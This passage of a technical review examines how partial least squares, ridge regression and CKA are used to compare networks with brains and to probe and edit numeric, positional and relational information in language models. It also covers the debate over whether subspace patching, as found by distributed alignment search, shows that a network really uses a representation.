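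Regression from network to brain also doesn't penalise a network for activity that has no counterpart in the brain. If we concatenate layers from two unrelated networks, the combined layer contains all the activity of both. Given enough images, it would predict the neurons at least as well as the better of the two layers, although we wouldn't call the combination more brain-like.

### A brain of known architecture

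Researchers often take a high score as support for the hypothesis behind a model's design, such as the idea that the visual cortex relies on feedback connections. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this inference in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew.

In a first test on real recordings, 15 image classifiers of quite different designs scored nearly the same in the later visual areas. The standard deviations of their scores were 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 (an intermediate visual area) and 0.016 in IT. Some models stood out only in V1, and those had a first stage designed to imitate V1. Either the designs are about equally good models of the later areas, or the score cannot distinguish between them.

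For the main test, Han and colleagues used six architectures (the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer). Each in turn was the target, standing in for the brain, and all six were candidates. The candidate with the same architecture as the target was a separately trained copy, except for MLP-Mixer, where it had identical weights. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, used 3,200 images of synthetic objects from a Brain-Score benchmark, and fitted ridge regression instead of PLS. A candidate's score was the median correlation over the target units, taken from the candidate's best layer. The conditions were much better than in any experiment on animals, because there was no noise, thousands of units were recorded, and the target's architecture was among the candidates.

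The right architecture scored highest for most target layers, but another network scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some ResNet18 layers, CORnet-S scored highest, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections. In other cases the right architecture scored highest, but its lead over another candidate was not statistically significant. With CKA, the right architecture scored highest every time, though some of the wrong ones scored nearly as high.

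Images of texture and noise, which Brain-Score used to compare models of V1 and V2, separated the right architecture from the others less well than photographs or synthetic objects did. This was true even in the early layers, which would correspond to V1 and V2.

Because no proposed model will match the brain in every detail, Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores could identify a target's general type of architecture. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers as models of VGG13, ResNet34 and a large vision transformer, leaving out the target's own architecture. The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal. Regression scores did not differ significantly between the groups for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of the transformer. For CKA scores, the same was true of one, seven and seven layers, respectively. A researcher who tried only a few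 networks of each type could easily have picked the wrong type.

Han and colleagues read these results in two ways. On the optimistic reading, the measures identify architectures reasonably well under ideal conditions, and better in deeper layers, so more natural images and more recorded neurons should help. On the pessimistic reading, real conditions are far from ideal, and the scores may already be near their limit. AlexNet predicts the brain about as well as it predicts another AlexNet, so a network with the brain's true architecture might not score any higher. They therefore recommend testing claims about architecture separately, using anatomy or images designed to tell particular architectures apart.

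The high score behind the confusion between ResNet18 and CORnet-S may correctly indicate that their activations are similar, since different architectures can learn similar functions. The mistake would then be to infer similar wiring from similar activations.

### The dispute over brain scores

In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) go further and doubt that the score even reliably identifies brain-like models. They argue that the field never agreed on what makes a model of the brain good, adopted predictive accuracy as a substitute, and then overfitted to it. They call this an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A second version of the paper, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, starts from a case in which the most predictive models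 did not match key properties of the neural circuit.

Their explanation is that the scores largely reflect which relations are easy to fit with linear regression. The earlier two-coordinate layer shows how this can happen with PLS. Rescaling one coordinate raised the share of the target that a single component explained from 76% to 100%, so a benchmark with a fixed number of components could rank two layers far apart even though they contain the same information.

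Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined which image features the predictions depend on. They reused the IT recordings from Brain-Score and compared predictions for pairs of images showing the same object on the same or different backgrounds. If the score reflected object recognition, changing the background should have made little difference. They conclude that how well a network predicts IT is not a good measure of how closely the network resembles IT.

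One argument for regression is that a comparison needs some flexibility. Even two animals of the same species do not have neurons that match one to one, so a model can't be expected to match either animal that way. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers adopted linear mappings, which predict typical subjects accurately. It also acknowledges that such mappings may be too flexible to distinguish the brain's mechanism from alternatives, a concern that has led others to propose stricter ones. A mapping has to be flexible enough to predict one animal's neurons from another's, but there is little reason to allow a model more flexibility than that.

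*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) checked whether Brain-Score favours models with more features. The number of features in a model's best layer had a correlation of 0.46 with its score for V4 and no significant correlation with its score for IT. Models with higher neural scores also predicted behaviour better, with correlations of 0.65 for V4 and 0.87 for IT. This is some evidence that the scores measure more than a quirk of regression. The feature count is a weaker check, because a layer with thousands of features may vary in only a few directions, and regression is sensitive to how the variance is spread over those directions.

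A more recent experiment raises a harder problem for rankings. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) adjusted trained image classifiers to raise or lower their Brain-Score for IT while holding their outputs fixed. The adjustments moved the score of the model at the top of the neural leaderboard anywhere from 0.618 to 0.719. This range of 0.101 is wider than the spread of 0.075 across the trained models compared, and its upper end is above all of them. Researchers use the ranking to decide which architectures and training objectives produce brain-like networks, but here the score varied this much within one architecture computing the same outputs. The result is still compatible with treating Brain-Score as a measure of internal representations, since networks with the same outputs may well differ in how brain-like they are.

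Controlling neurons is a more demanding test of a model than predicting their responses. The researcher uses the model to generate an image that should drive a neuron to a chosen level of activity, shows the image to the animal and records the response. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, report that models that accurately predict responses to natural images differ greatly in how well they control neurons.

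## What has partial least squares found inside language models?

Researchers who fit PLS to a language model usually then change the activations along the directions they find and check whether the model's answers change. Heinzerling and Inui began this line of work with birth years and other numbers. Later studies have applied the same procedure to comparisons between people, correlated attributes, and the order in which a text introduces people and facts.

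### Six numeric properties

Heinzerling and Inui took 1,000 well-known people or places for each of six properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The targets were the model's own answers, and the activations came from a layer about 30% of the way through the model. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Property | Best R² | Components at best R² | Components for 95% of best R² |
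|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral 7B gave similar results. Falcon 7B was harder to predict, with an R² of 0.75 for birth year and 0.61 for death year. Elevation had the lowest R² in all four models. The models' mistakes about mountains and towns can't explain this, because the targets include those mistakes. The models may compute their answers in later layers, or the relation may not be linear.

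Regression on principal components needed many more components than PLS to predict the same answers. In an earlier study of Llama 2, Gurnee and Tegmark kept 50 to 100 principal components. The smaller PLS counts show how quickly PLS reaches its best prediction, not how many dimensions a property occupies.

The controls with shuffled labels and random representations predicted nothing. This also shows that these R² values are held-out, since PLS would have fitted shuffled birth years well in-sample.

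### Moving an answer

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether the directions affect the output by adding multiples of each component's direction to the hidden states for 100 people or places not used for fitting. They tried 80 multiples, from negative to positive, over a range meant to match the natural spread of activations along the direction. Later layers can partly undo a change to a single hidden state, so they edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name.

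They measured Spearman's rank correlation between the size of the edit and the number in the answer. This is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks, so it depends on whether the answer rises with the edit, not on how far.

Without any edit, Llama 2 13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Edits along the fifth birth-year component changed the answer from 1880 at the most negative edit, through 1902, to 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The first component had a lower rank correlation, 0.91. Positive edits along it raised the answer to 1941, but increasingly negative edits changed it to 1619, then 1888, then 1815.

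The first four components already reach 95% of the best R² for birth year, so the fifth adds little to the prediction. Yet the fifth moved the model's answer most steadily. This suggests that the PLS order, which reflects covariance with the targets, is a poor guide to a component's effect on the model. But this example covers only one person, and the fifth component may not work best for others.

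Across the 100 test cases, the rank correlation averaged 0.84 for birth year. Of the six properties, the average was highest for elevation (0.88), which had by far the lowest R², and lowest for longitude (0.55), which had an R² of 0.79. So how well a probe predicts a property is weak evidence of how steadily an edit will move the answer.

A high rank correlation does not require fine control either. If the answer is 1902 for the lower half of the edits and 1929 for the upper half, the rank correlation is about 0.87. Many of the actual changes were abrupt. Without edits, the model gives the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. Negative edits lowered this to 12,000, and positive edits raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the answers tend toward numbers common in the training text.

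Heinzerling and Inui chose the layer by trying edits to birth year in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the best settings gave a correlation of 0.99. This choice favours that model and property, but it can't have inflated the results for other models and properties much. More seriously, they report no edits along random directions. A random direction might also change an answer, though there is no reason to expect it to shift most people's birth years the same way.

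### Side effects on other properties

Editing along a birth-year direction should change birth years but not populations. Heinzerling and Inui tested this by editing along one property's direction while asking about another. They added area, year of founding and start of working life to the original six properties. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation averaged 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller model, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53. They suggest that the smaller model uses a general scale from small to large, which it converts to a year or a height depending on the context, and that the larger model also has directions for particular properties.

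The full results matrix in the conference version of the paper supports a weaker contrast between the models. The nine on-target values for the larger model average only 0.74, so the gap between targeted and other properties is about 0.16, compared with 0.13 in the smaller model.

Averages like these also mix the effect of a direction with how readily each answer moves under any direction. A fairer comparison holds the question fixed and checks which of the nine directions moves its answer most steadily. In the larger model, the property's own direction did best for six of the nine questions and tied for best on a seventh. In the smaller model, it did best for five. We would expect about one if the directions were interchangeable. The directions are therefore partly specific to their properties in both models, despite the large side effects.

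Some side effects are reasonable. People born later tend to die later, so an edit that changes someone's birth year should perhaps change the death year too. But edits along the birth-year direction moved the start of working life as steadily as they moved birth year (0.84 for both), so from these results alone we could equally call it the direction for when a person was active.

### Comparing two people

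A model that recalls birth years might also use them to answer a question such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether PLS directions affect such comparisons. They started with 5,000 people and places, removed those whose dates or latitudes Llama 3 8B could not recall, and wrote 5,000 yes-or-no questions about pairs of those that remained. With the best of ten wordings, the model correctly answered about 75% of the birth and death questions but only 56% of the latitude questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

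They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name in the comparison question and used PLS with five components to predict the actual years or latitudes from it. R² exceeded 0.8 for all three properties. The relevant numbers are therefore available in the hidden states while the model processes the question, although nobody has asked for them directly.

For the intervention, they left the first name alone and changed the hidden state h at the end of the second:

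h ← h + α v/‖v‖,

where v is the direction of the first component and α sets the size of the edit. They counted how many answers changed, and compared this with the number that changed after an edit along a random direction. The PLS direction changed clearly more answers about births and deaths. The edits worked only in roughly the first half of the layers, presumably because the later layers had already passed the information on to other tokens. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they tested on births only, showed the same loss of effect in later layers.

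For latitude, the PLS direction was not much better than a random one. El-Shangiti and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy on these questions was close to chance. If the model does not compare latitudes, changing one should not affect its answer. In that case, a probe can decode latitude well from the question's hidden states, but the model barely uses it to answer.

The results for births and deaths would be more convincing if the measure had distinguished changes from no to yes from changes from yes to no. If an edit makes the second person appear younger, noes to "Was the first born before the second?" should become yeses, and yeses should stay the same. An edit that turned yeses into noes would get the same score under the published measure. El-Shangiti and colleagues also say they did not explore how the results depend on α, which sets the size of the edit. An edit that is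 too small changes nothing in any direction, and a large enough one may disrupt the answer in every direction, so the advantage over random directions could depend a lot on the size they chose.

### Telling one attribute from another

The side effects could arise because PLS picked up a correlate of the property. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* by testing each probe on attributes it had not been trained to predict. They reused Heinzerling and Inui's training sets of 1,000 and collected new test sets of 402 people, each with a birth year, a death year and a year when they started working, and 777 places, each with an area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

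The probes also predicted attributes other than their own well, especially among the three year attributes. The probe for the start of working life predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did. These two years have a rank correlation of 0.98 in Wikidata, so any probe that predicts one will predict the other, and an ordinary correlation cannot show which of the two it is tracking.

Partial correlation can help to separate them. If Ŷ is the probe's prediction, Y is one attribute and Z is the other, the partial correlation of Ŷ and Y given Z is

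r(Ŷ, Y | Z) = [r(Ŷ, Y) − r(Ŷ, Z) r(Y, Z)] / √[(1 − r(Ŷ, Z)²)(1 − r(Y, Z)²)].

It measures how strongly the prediction is still related to Y among people with similar values of Z. Takagi and colleagues call the result fidelity when Y is the attribute the probe was trained on, and contamination when Y is the other attribute and Z is the trained one.

For example, suppose a probe trained on the start of working life makes predictions that correlate at 0.90 with that year and at 0.92 with birth year, and the two years correlate at 0.98. Its fidelity is

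(0.90 − 0.92 × 0.98) / √[(1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.98²)] = −0.0016 / 0.078 ≈ −0.02,

and its contamination is

(0.92 − 0.90 × 0.98) / √[(1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.98²)] = 0.038 / 0.087 ≈ 0.44.

Among people born in the same year, this probe does not predict who started working earlier, so it is really measuring birth year. You couldn't tell this from the ordinary correlations, which differ by only 0.02 and would both look like success.

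The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were similar. The probe for the start of working life had a contamination above 0.4 and a fidelity below 0.2, while the birth-year probe had a contamination below 0.2 and a fidelity that peaked above 0.3. The population probe also did better than the area probe. It had a fidelity above 0.7 and a contamination below 0.3, compared with a fidelity below 0.6 and a contamination above 0.4 for the area probe.

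Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store common facts such as birth years more strongly, and that rarer attributes become mixed up with them. The labels could also explain part of the difference. A birth year is usually definite, but the start of a working life might be a first job, a first book or a first film. If a probe tracked the true start of each career perfectly but Wikidata's dates were off by a few years, birth year would help to explain the probe's predictions after controlling for the recorded date, and the probe would appear contaminated by birth year.

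Some of the overlap between attributes may also come from the prompts. To measure the overlap, Takagi and colleagues applied a probe for one attribute to hidden states from questions about another. If a probe for the start of working life predicts birth year from "In what year was Karl Popper born?", it may be picking up whichever year the question asks for. They repeated the test with prompts that contained only a name. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average strength of the correlations with other attributes fell from 0.25 to 0.21, so most of the overlap does not depend on the question.

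But real correlations between attributes do not explain all of it. Some probes' predictions correlated more strongly with another attribute than the two attributes correlated with each other. The earlier edits are also evidence of this. Latitude and population have a rank correlation of −0.29 in Wikidata, so if the edits worked through knowledge of the world, raising latitude should have lowered the population the model gave. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, population instead rose with the edit, at a rank correlation of 0.50. A shared scale for small and large numbers would explain this better.

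Numbers elsewhere in the prompt can also shift a probe's predictions. Takagi and colleagues put up to eight worked examples before a question, such as the areas of other cities before a question about Sapporo. The probe's prediction at the final question mark tended to be higher when the example answers were higher, even after controlling for the right answer. The model's own answers shifted in the same direction, and the shift was larger with more examples and in smaller models. In the larger models, the examples affected the answers less than they affected the probe's predictions, so these models may partly correct for the examples in ways the linear probe does not capture.

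Partial correlation, as used here, controls for one suspected correlate at a time. A probe could pass separate tests for death year and the start of working life while tracking a mixture of the two, or something nobody measured, such as when a person became famous.

### Order and meaning in a story

The studies described so far concern facts that a model learned in training. To answer questions about a new text, a model must also keep track of who did what in it. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) examines this with short stories that give four facts about each of three people or things. In one set, each story gives where each person was born, where they live now, which city they love and which they dislike.

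Each fact ends in a word such as "Berlin". The hidden state at that word had two numerical targets, the person's position in the order the story introduces people (1 to 3) and the relation's position (1 to 4). If Jose is the second person and his current home is the second relation, "Berlin" gets the targets 2 and 2. Every such word belongs to one of 12 cells. There were 1,000 stories in each of five domains, including cities, jobs and countries.

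In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, PLS predicted both numbers almost perfectly from the middle layers, and the fit levelled off at two to five components. The words formed a grid when plotted along the first two components, with people in one direction and relations in the other. This grid adds little to the prediction result, because the targets are grid coordinates and any probe that predicts them almost perfectly with two components will lay out the words that way.

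Dai and colleagues also replaced 1, 2, 3, 4 with unevenly spaced numbers such as 1, 5, 30, 100, and PLS predicted these nearly as well. They conclude that the model represents the order of the cells and not their exact numbers. But a layer with a separate direction for every cell, like the earlier layer with one unit per decade, would let a linear probe predict any numbers assigned to the cells. Numbers out of order, such as 1, 3, 2, 4, would have made a better test. If PLS needed more components to predict those, that would show that the order matters.

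In their first intervention, Dai and colleagues moved the hidden state of a word in the story to many different points on the plane of the first two components. They then asked a question that requires the model to infer a relation from one example: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean now lives in Perm, so the right answer is Berlin, where Jose now lives. They recorded the right word's logit, which is its score before conversion into a probability. The logit was highest when the word's hidden state lay near its own cell, and it fell smoothly as the state moved away. The resulting map of the plane has regions that mostly correspond to the cells, though some cells are missing in some domains. There the logits of different words overlap, so two dimensions are probably too few to separate them.

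As a control, they took a hidden state's scores along the PLS directions and added them either along those same directions or along random ones. Larger additions reduced accuracy substantially along the PLS directions but hardly at all along the random ones. So the model can tolerate changes to its hidden states along other directions.

Dai and colleagues also tested edits that should replace the original answer with a specific other answer. They computed the average difference between neighbouring positions within a five-dimensional PLS subspace and added it to the hidden states at "Perm", at "Jose" or at the final word of the question. Moving "Perm" one relation further along should make the model retrieve the next fact about Jose, which is the city he loves. In all five domains, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the predicted answer rose. This is better evidence than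 a count of changed answers, because a general disruption would not favour one particular wrong answer. However, they chose the strength of these edits by searching over values from 0.4 to 1.6.

The relation's number is harder to interpret because it could stand for either position or meaning. Within each domain, each relation always had the same number. In the stories about cities, birthplace was always relation 1 and the disliked city was always relation 4. A probe could therefore predict the number 4 by detecting dislike, without any information about order. The people's numbers do not have this problem, since the names changed from story to story.

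In one of several tests of this question, Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts about the second and third people but kept the original numbers. Probes fitted to the ordinary stories still predicted these numbers in the shuffled ones with an R² of around 0.8, and vice versa. So the probe does not just count words or facts within a sentence. It could be picking up either the order in which the story first introduced the relations or their meaning. This test can't separate the two because the first person's facts kept the usual order.

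A second test suggests that the PLS subspace carries meaning as well as position. The researchers wrote stories in which some of the four relations were similar, for example one job that a person has and three that the person hates. Words with similar relations had similar hidden states within the PLS subspace, and this pattern was clearer there than in a random subspace. Similarity of meaning should have made no difference if the subspace carried only position.

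A probe for pure position should also work in every domain, but probes fitted to one domain often did badly in another. Dai and colleagues found that performance improved if they first added the average difference between the two domains to each hidden state. They take this to mean that the domains share a structure and differ by a shift. However, they computed a separate shift for each cell, so applying it requires knowing the numbers that the probe is supposed to predict. These shifts move each cell's average to match that cell's average in the other domain, so the probe would do well even if the two domains had no structure in common. They acknowledge that the shifts may contain information about the cells, and in some cases the shift alone predicted the numbers better than the original hidden state did. A single shift for all 12 cells would be a fairer test.

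The probe for people may be useful when a model's answers follow stereotypes. Dai and colleagues tested it on passages that state indirectly whether a nurse or a chief executive is male or female. When the passage contradicted the stereotype, asking the model directly gave the right answer about 56% of the time, while the probe found the right person 94% of the time. A method by Feng and colleagues, which finds the subspace using second derivatives instead of PLS, reached about 83%. The model had therefore represented what the passage stated, even when its answer followed the stereotype.

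### Directions that attention compares

PLS relates hidden states to numbers the researcher supplies. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to relate two sets of vectors that the model itself compares. An attention head computes a vector called a query for the current token and a vector called a key for each token it can look back to. The larger the product qᵀk of a query and a key, the more the head attends to the key's token.

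To find the part of this comparison that depends on a given feature, Lee and colleagues collect pairs of queries and keys in which the feature matches and pairs in which it does not. They keep everything else the same as far as possible. For each group, they average the matrix qkᵀ over the pairs, and then take the difference:

ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matching pairs − average of qkᵀ over other pairs.

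The SVD of ΔC pairs directions in query space with directions in key space. The estimated rank is the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of their squares.

If we put the queries in a table X and the keys in a table Y, with one row per pair, the average of qkᵀ is XᵀY divided by the number of pairs. The SVD of XᵀY is the first step of PLS. Like PLS, Lee and colleagues' method does not whiten the data, but it differs in two ways. The feature enters through the choice of pairs instead of a column of targets, so nobody has to assign numbers to categories or positions. The method also does not subtract the means from X and Y.

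The matrix is also directly related to what the head does. The sum of its diagonal entries is the average of qᵀk for matching pairs minus the average for the others. Apart from a constant factor, this difference is how much higher the attention score is for a match. The covariance between activations and birth years in ordinary PLS has no such relation to the model's computation.

Lee and colleagues first trained small attention heads on artificial tasks where they knew how many dimensions each feature had. The method recovered the right ranks as long as the head had room for all the features. Otherwise, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong.

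They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a category named in the prompt, such as fruit. For these heads, each category gave a matrix of rank 1. The setup nearly guarantees this result, because all the queries in one category's matrix are for the same category. If their remaining variation is unrelated to the keys, ΔC is the average query times the difference between two average keys, which always has rank 1. Ordinary PLS would find nothing here, because subtracting the mean would remove the average query.

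The ranks for a second task are more informative. The prompts placed nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the box by the object's position (the jam was the second object mentioned) or by its identity. To isolate position, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same object and shuffled the order. To isolate identity, they compared the boxes of two objects in prompts that differed only in which object the question named. Position usually gave a rank of 2 or 3, and identity a rank of 9 or 10. This design separates the two explanations, which could not be told apart in the stories of Dai and colleagues because the relations always came in the same order.

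They then intervened by swapping the parts of two boxes' keys that lie in one of the subspaces. Swapping either the position part or the identity part moved some of the head's attention from the correct box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. In the category experiment, swapping the parts in a five-dimensional subspace shifted much more attention than a random swap, but not all of it, so the heads also use something the five categories do not cover. These experiments measured attention, not the model's final answer.

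Because qᵀk is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues can also split each attention score into a part from position, a part from identity and a remainder. In one example, the head gave some of its score to one wrong box because of position and to another because of identity, errors that the final attention pattern would largely hide. If the two subspaces overlap, the split depends on which one the researcher removes first. The researcher must also decide in advance what counts as a feature. In the artificial tasks, the heads split a variable that the researchers had treated as one feature into several independent parts.

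## If changing the fitted subspace changes the output, has the network been shown to use it?

In several PLS studies, changing a model's activations along fitted directions also changed its answers. This shows that later layers respond to such edits. For the network to use the subspace, the subspace's contents must also help produce the output on ordinary inputs, without edits. Editing along a direction can change the output even if the network doesn't use that direction on ordinary inputs.

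### A patch that creates its own effect

A common edit is a patch along a direction, which gives one input (the recipient) the score that another input (the donor) has along it. If v is a direction of length 1, h the recipient's activations and h′ the donor's, the patch replaces h with

h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh) v.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out that a patch can change the output in the intended way only if the two inputs have different scores along v and later layers respond to changes along v. A direction that normally carries the property meets both conditions, but so can the sum of two directions that each meet only one. Makelov and colleagues call the first of these disconnected, because it varies with the property but has no effect on the output, and the second dormant, because it could affect the output but has the same value for every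 input.

Suppose that every input has a property equal to 1 or −1, and that a layer has two units. Unit 1 copies the property, but no later layer reads it. Unit 2 is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. The property reaches the output through a connection that bypasses this layer, so

output = property + 2 × unit 2.

The donor has property 1 and activations (1, 0). The recipient has property −1, activations (−1, 0) and output −1. We patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two scores are 1/√2 and −1/√2. They differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 v = (1, 1) to the recipient's activations, which become (0, 1). The output rises by 2, from −1 to 1, and now equals the donor's output.

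Replacing the recipient's whole layer with the donor's gives the activations (1, 0) and leaves the output at −1, because the layer contributes nothing to the output for either input. The patch along v changes the output by turning a difference in unit 1 into activity in unit 2, which never happens in a normal run. So the patch has not switched a property that the network uses from this layer, although it looks as if it has.

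If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the patch changes the dormant part in proportion to cos α sin α. This change is largest at 45 degrees, where v mixes the two directions equally. A method that searches for the most effective patch will therefore tend to find such mixtures where they exist. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this kind of search, using gradient descent to find the direction whose patching best produces the intended output.

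### Demonstrations in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The signal travels in the residual stream, the running sum to which every part of the network adds its output.

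The MLP in layer 8, which processes each token separately, lies between the two groups of heads but had seemed to play no significant part. Its output matrix reduces its 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity are therefore disconnected, meaning that they have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the gap between the scores (logits) of the right and wrong names a patch closed. At 100% the gap is closed on average, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher on average.

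| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction behaves like v in the example. Most of its effect depends on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly shifts the output in the opposite direction. This disconnected part has a length of about 0.65 and the connected part about 0.75, close to the equal mixture expected from the argument. Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording.

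Using more dimensions did not help. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP closed 62% of the gap, but only 17% once Makelov and colleagues separated the disconnected and connected parts and patched both. They also repeated the search with random MLP weights, adding the resulting change to the real MLP's output, and found a direction with a larger effect than the original. A direction like this can therefore exist because of the MLP's position in the network, regardless of what the MLP has learned.

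In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole MLP activation. They use this to explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

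There is independent evidence that the network uses the direction in the residual stream. The direction has a cosine of 0.78 with the one the name-picking heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to produce the signal were also the only ones whose output along the direction depended on the order of the names.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a good direction may have a disconnected part too.

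Their example is a small network from the original paper. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x) for an input x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the one that really carries the input. Patching that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But when Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2) remains, and patching with this vector raises the output only to 1.8. The third unit keeps 20% of its effect, so it would count as illusory on this test.

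That figure holds only if the shortened vector is left at its reduced length. Patching along the subspace it spans requires a vector of length 1, which makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result worse, but here it makes it better. The third unit therefore passes the test. The supposedly illusory direction, the sum of the first two units, also passes, because its connected part points the same way as the third unit's, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

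Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the illusory direction takes over the role of the third unit. So calling it illusory only makes sense if it is meaningful to divide the network into its original units, or into larger parts such as MLPs. In the two-unit example, we likewise have to treat the bypass as separate from the layer. Makelov and colleagues defend such divisions by arguing that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work.

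Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP patch changed the model's prediction to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. A patch could close half the gap by lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a consistent shift from one of them matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was fitted to and tested on the same pair of facts, so it might do nothing more general than produce that answer.

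The two groups still disagree about whether the MLP is idle or contains two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation implausible because they expect to find such directions in most MLPs between two communicating parts of a network. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of cancellation as an interesting discovery about the network's causal structure. The groups largely agree on the practical question. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, patches changed the answer as intended 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP, and they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position.

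*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) extends the problem beyond DAS by showing that various common interventions produce activations unlike those of normal runs. This divergence can be harmless, or it can trigger otherwise dormant behaviour. The paper reduces it with an extra training penalty in simple settings, but has no general method for telling which divergences are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such a method is hard to test partly because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

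### When the map can be any shape

Researchers also use interventions to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They choose an intermediate variable in the algorithm, map the activations to it, and swap its value between two inputs. If the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. DAS requires the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without this restriction.

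They prove that a suitable map then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- Some activations in every layer lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

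The map can work as a lookup table, like the flexible probes that Pimentel and colleagues discuss, with a distinct entry for each input and every swap sent to activations that give the desired output.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on the same name-completion task. With a nonlinear map, swaps gave the predicted output every time, even in models with random weights. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. The fit of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

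The theorem therefore doesn't apply to PLS, RRR or CCA, whose maps are linear and usually of low rank. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so a linear map may also learn part of the task. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in a random MLP was linear and one-dimensional. Fitting even one direction in a layer of 4,096 units means choosing 4,095 numbers.

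Testing any of these maps on new inputs is a useful check. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, their fitted map failed. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

### How exposed are directions fitted to labels?

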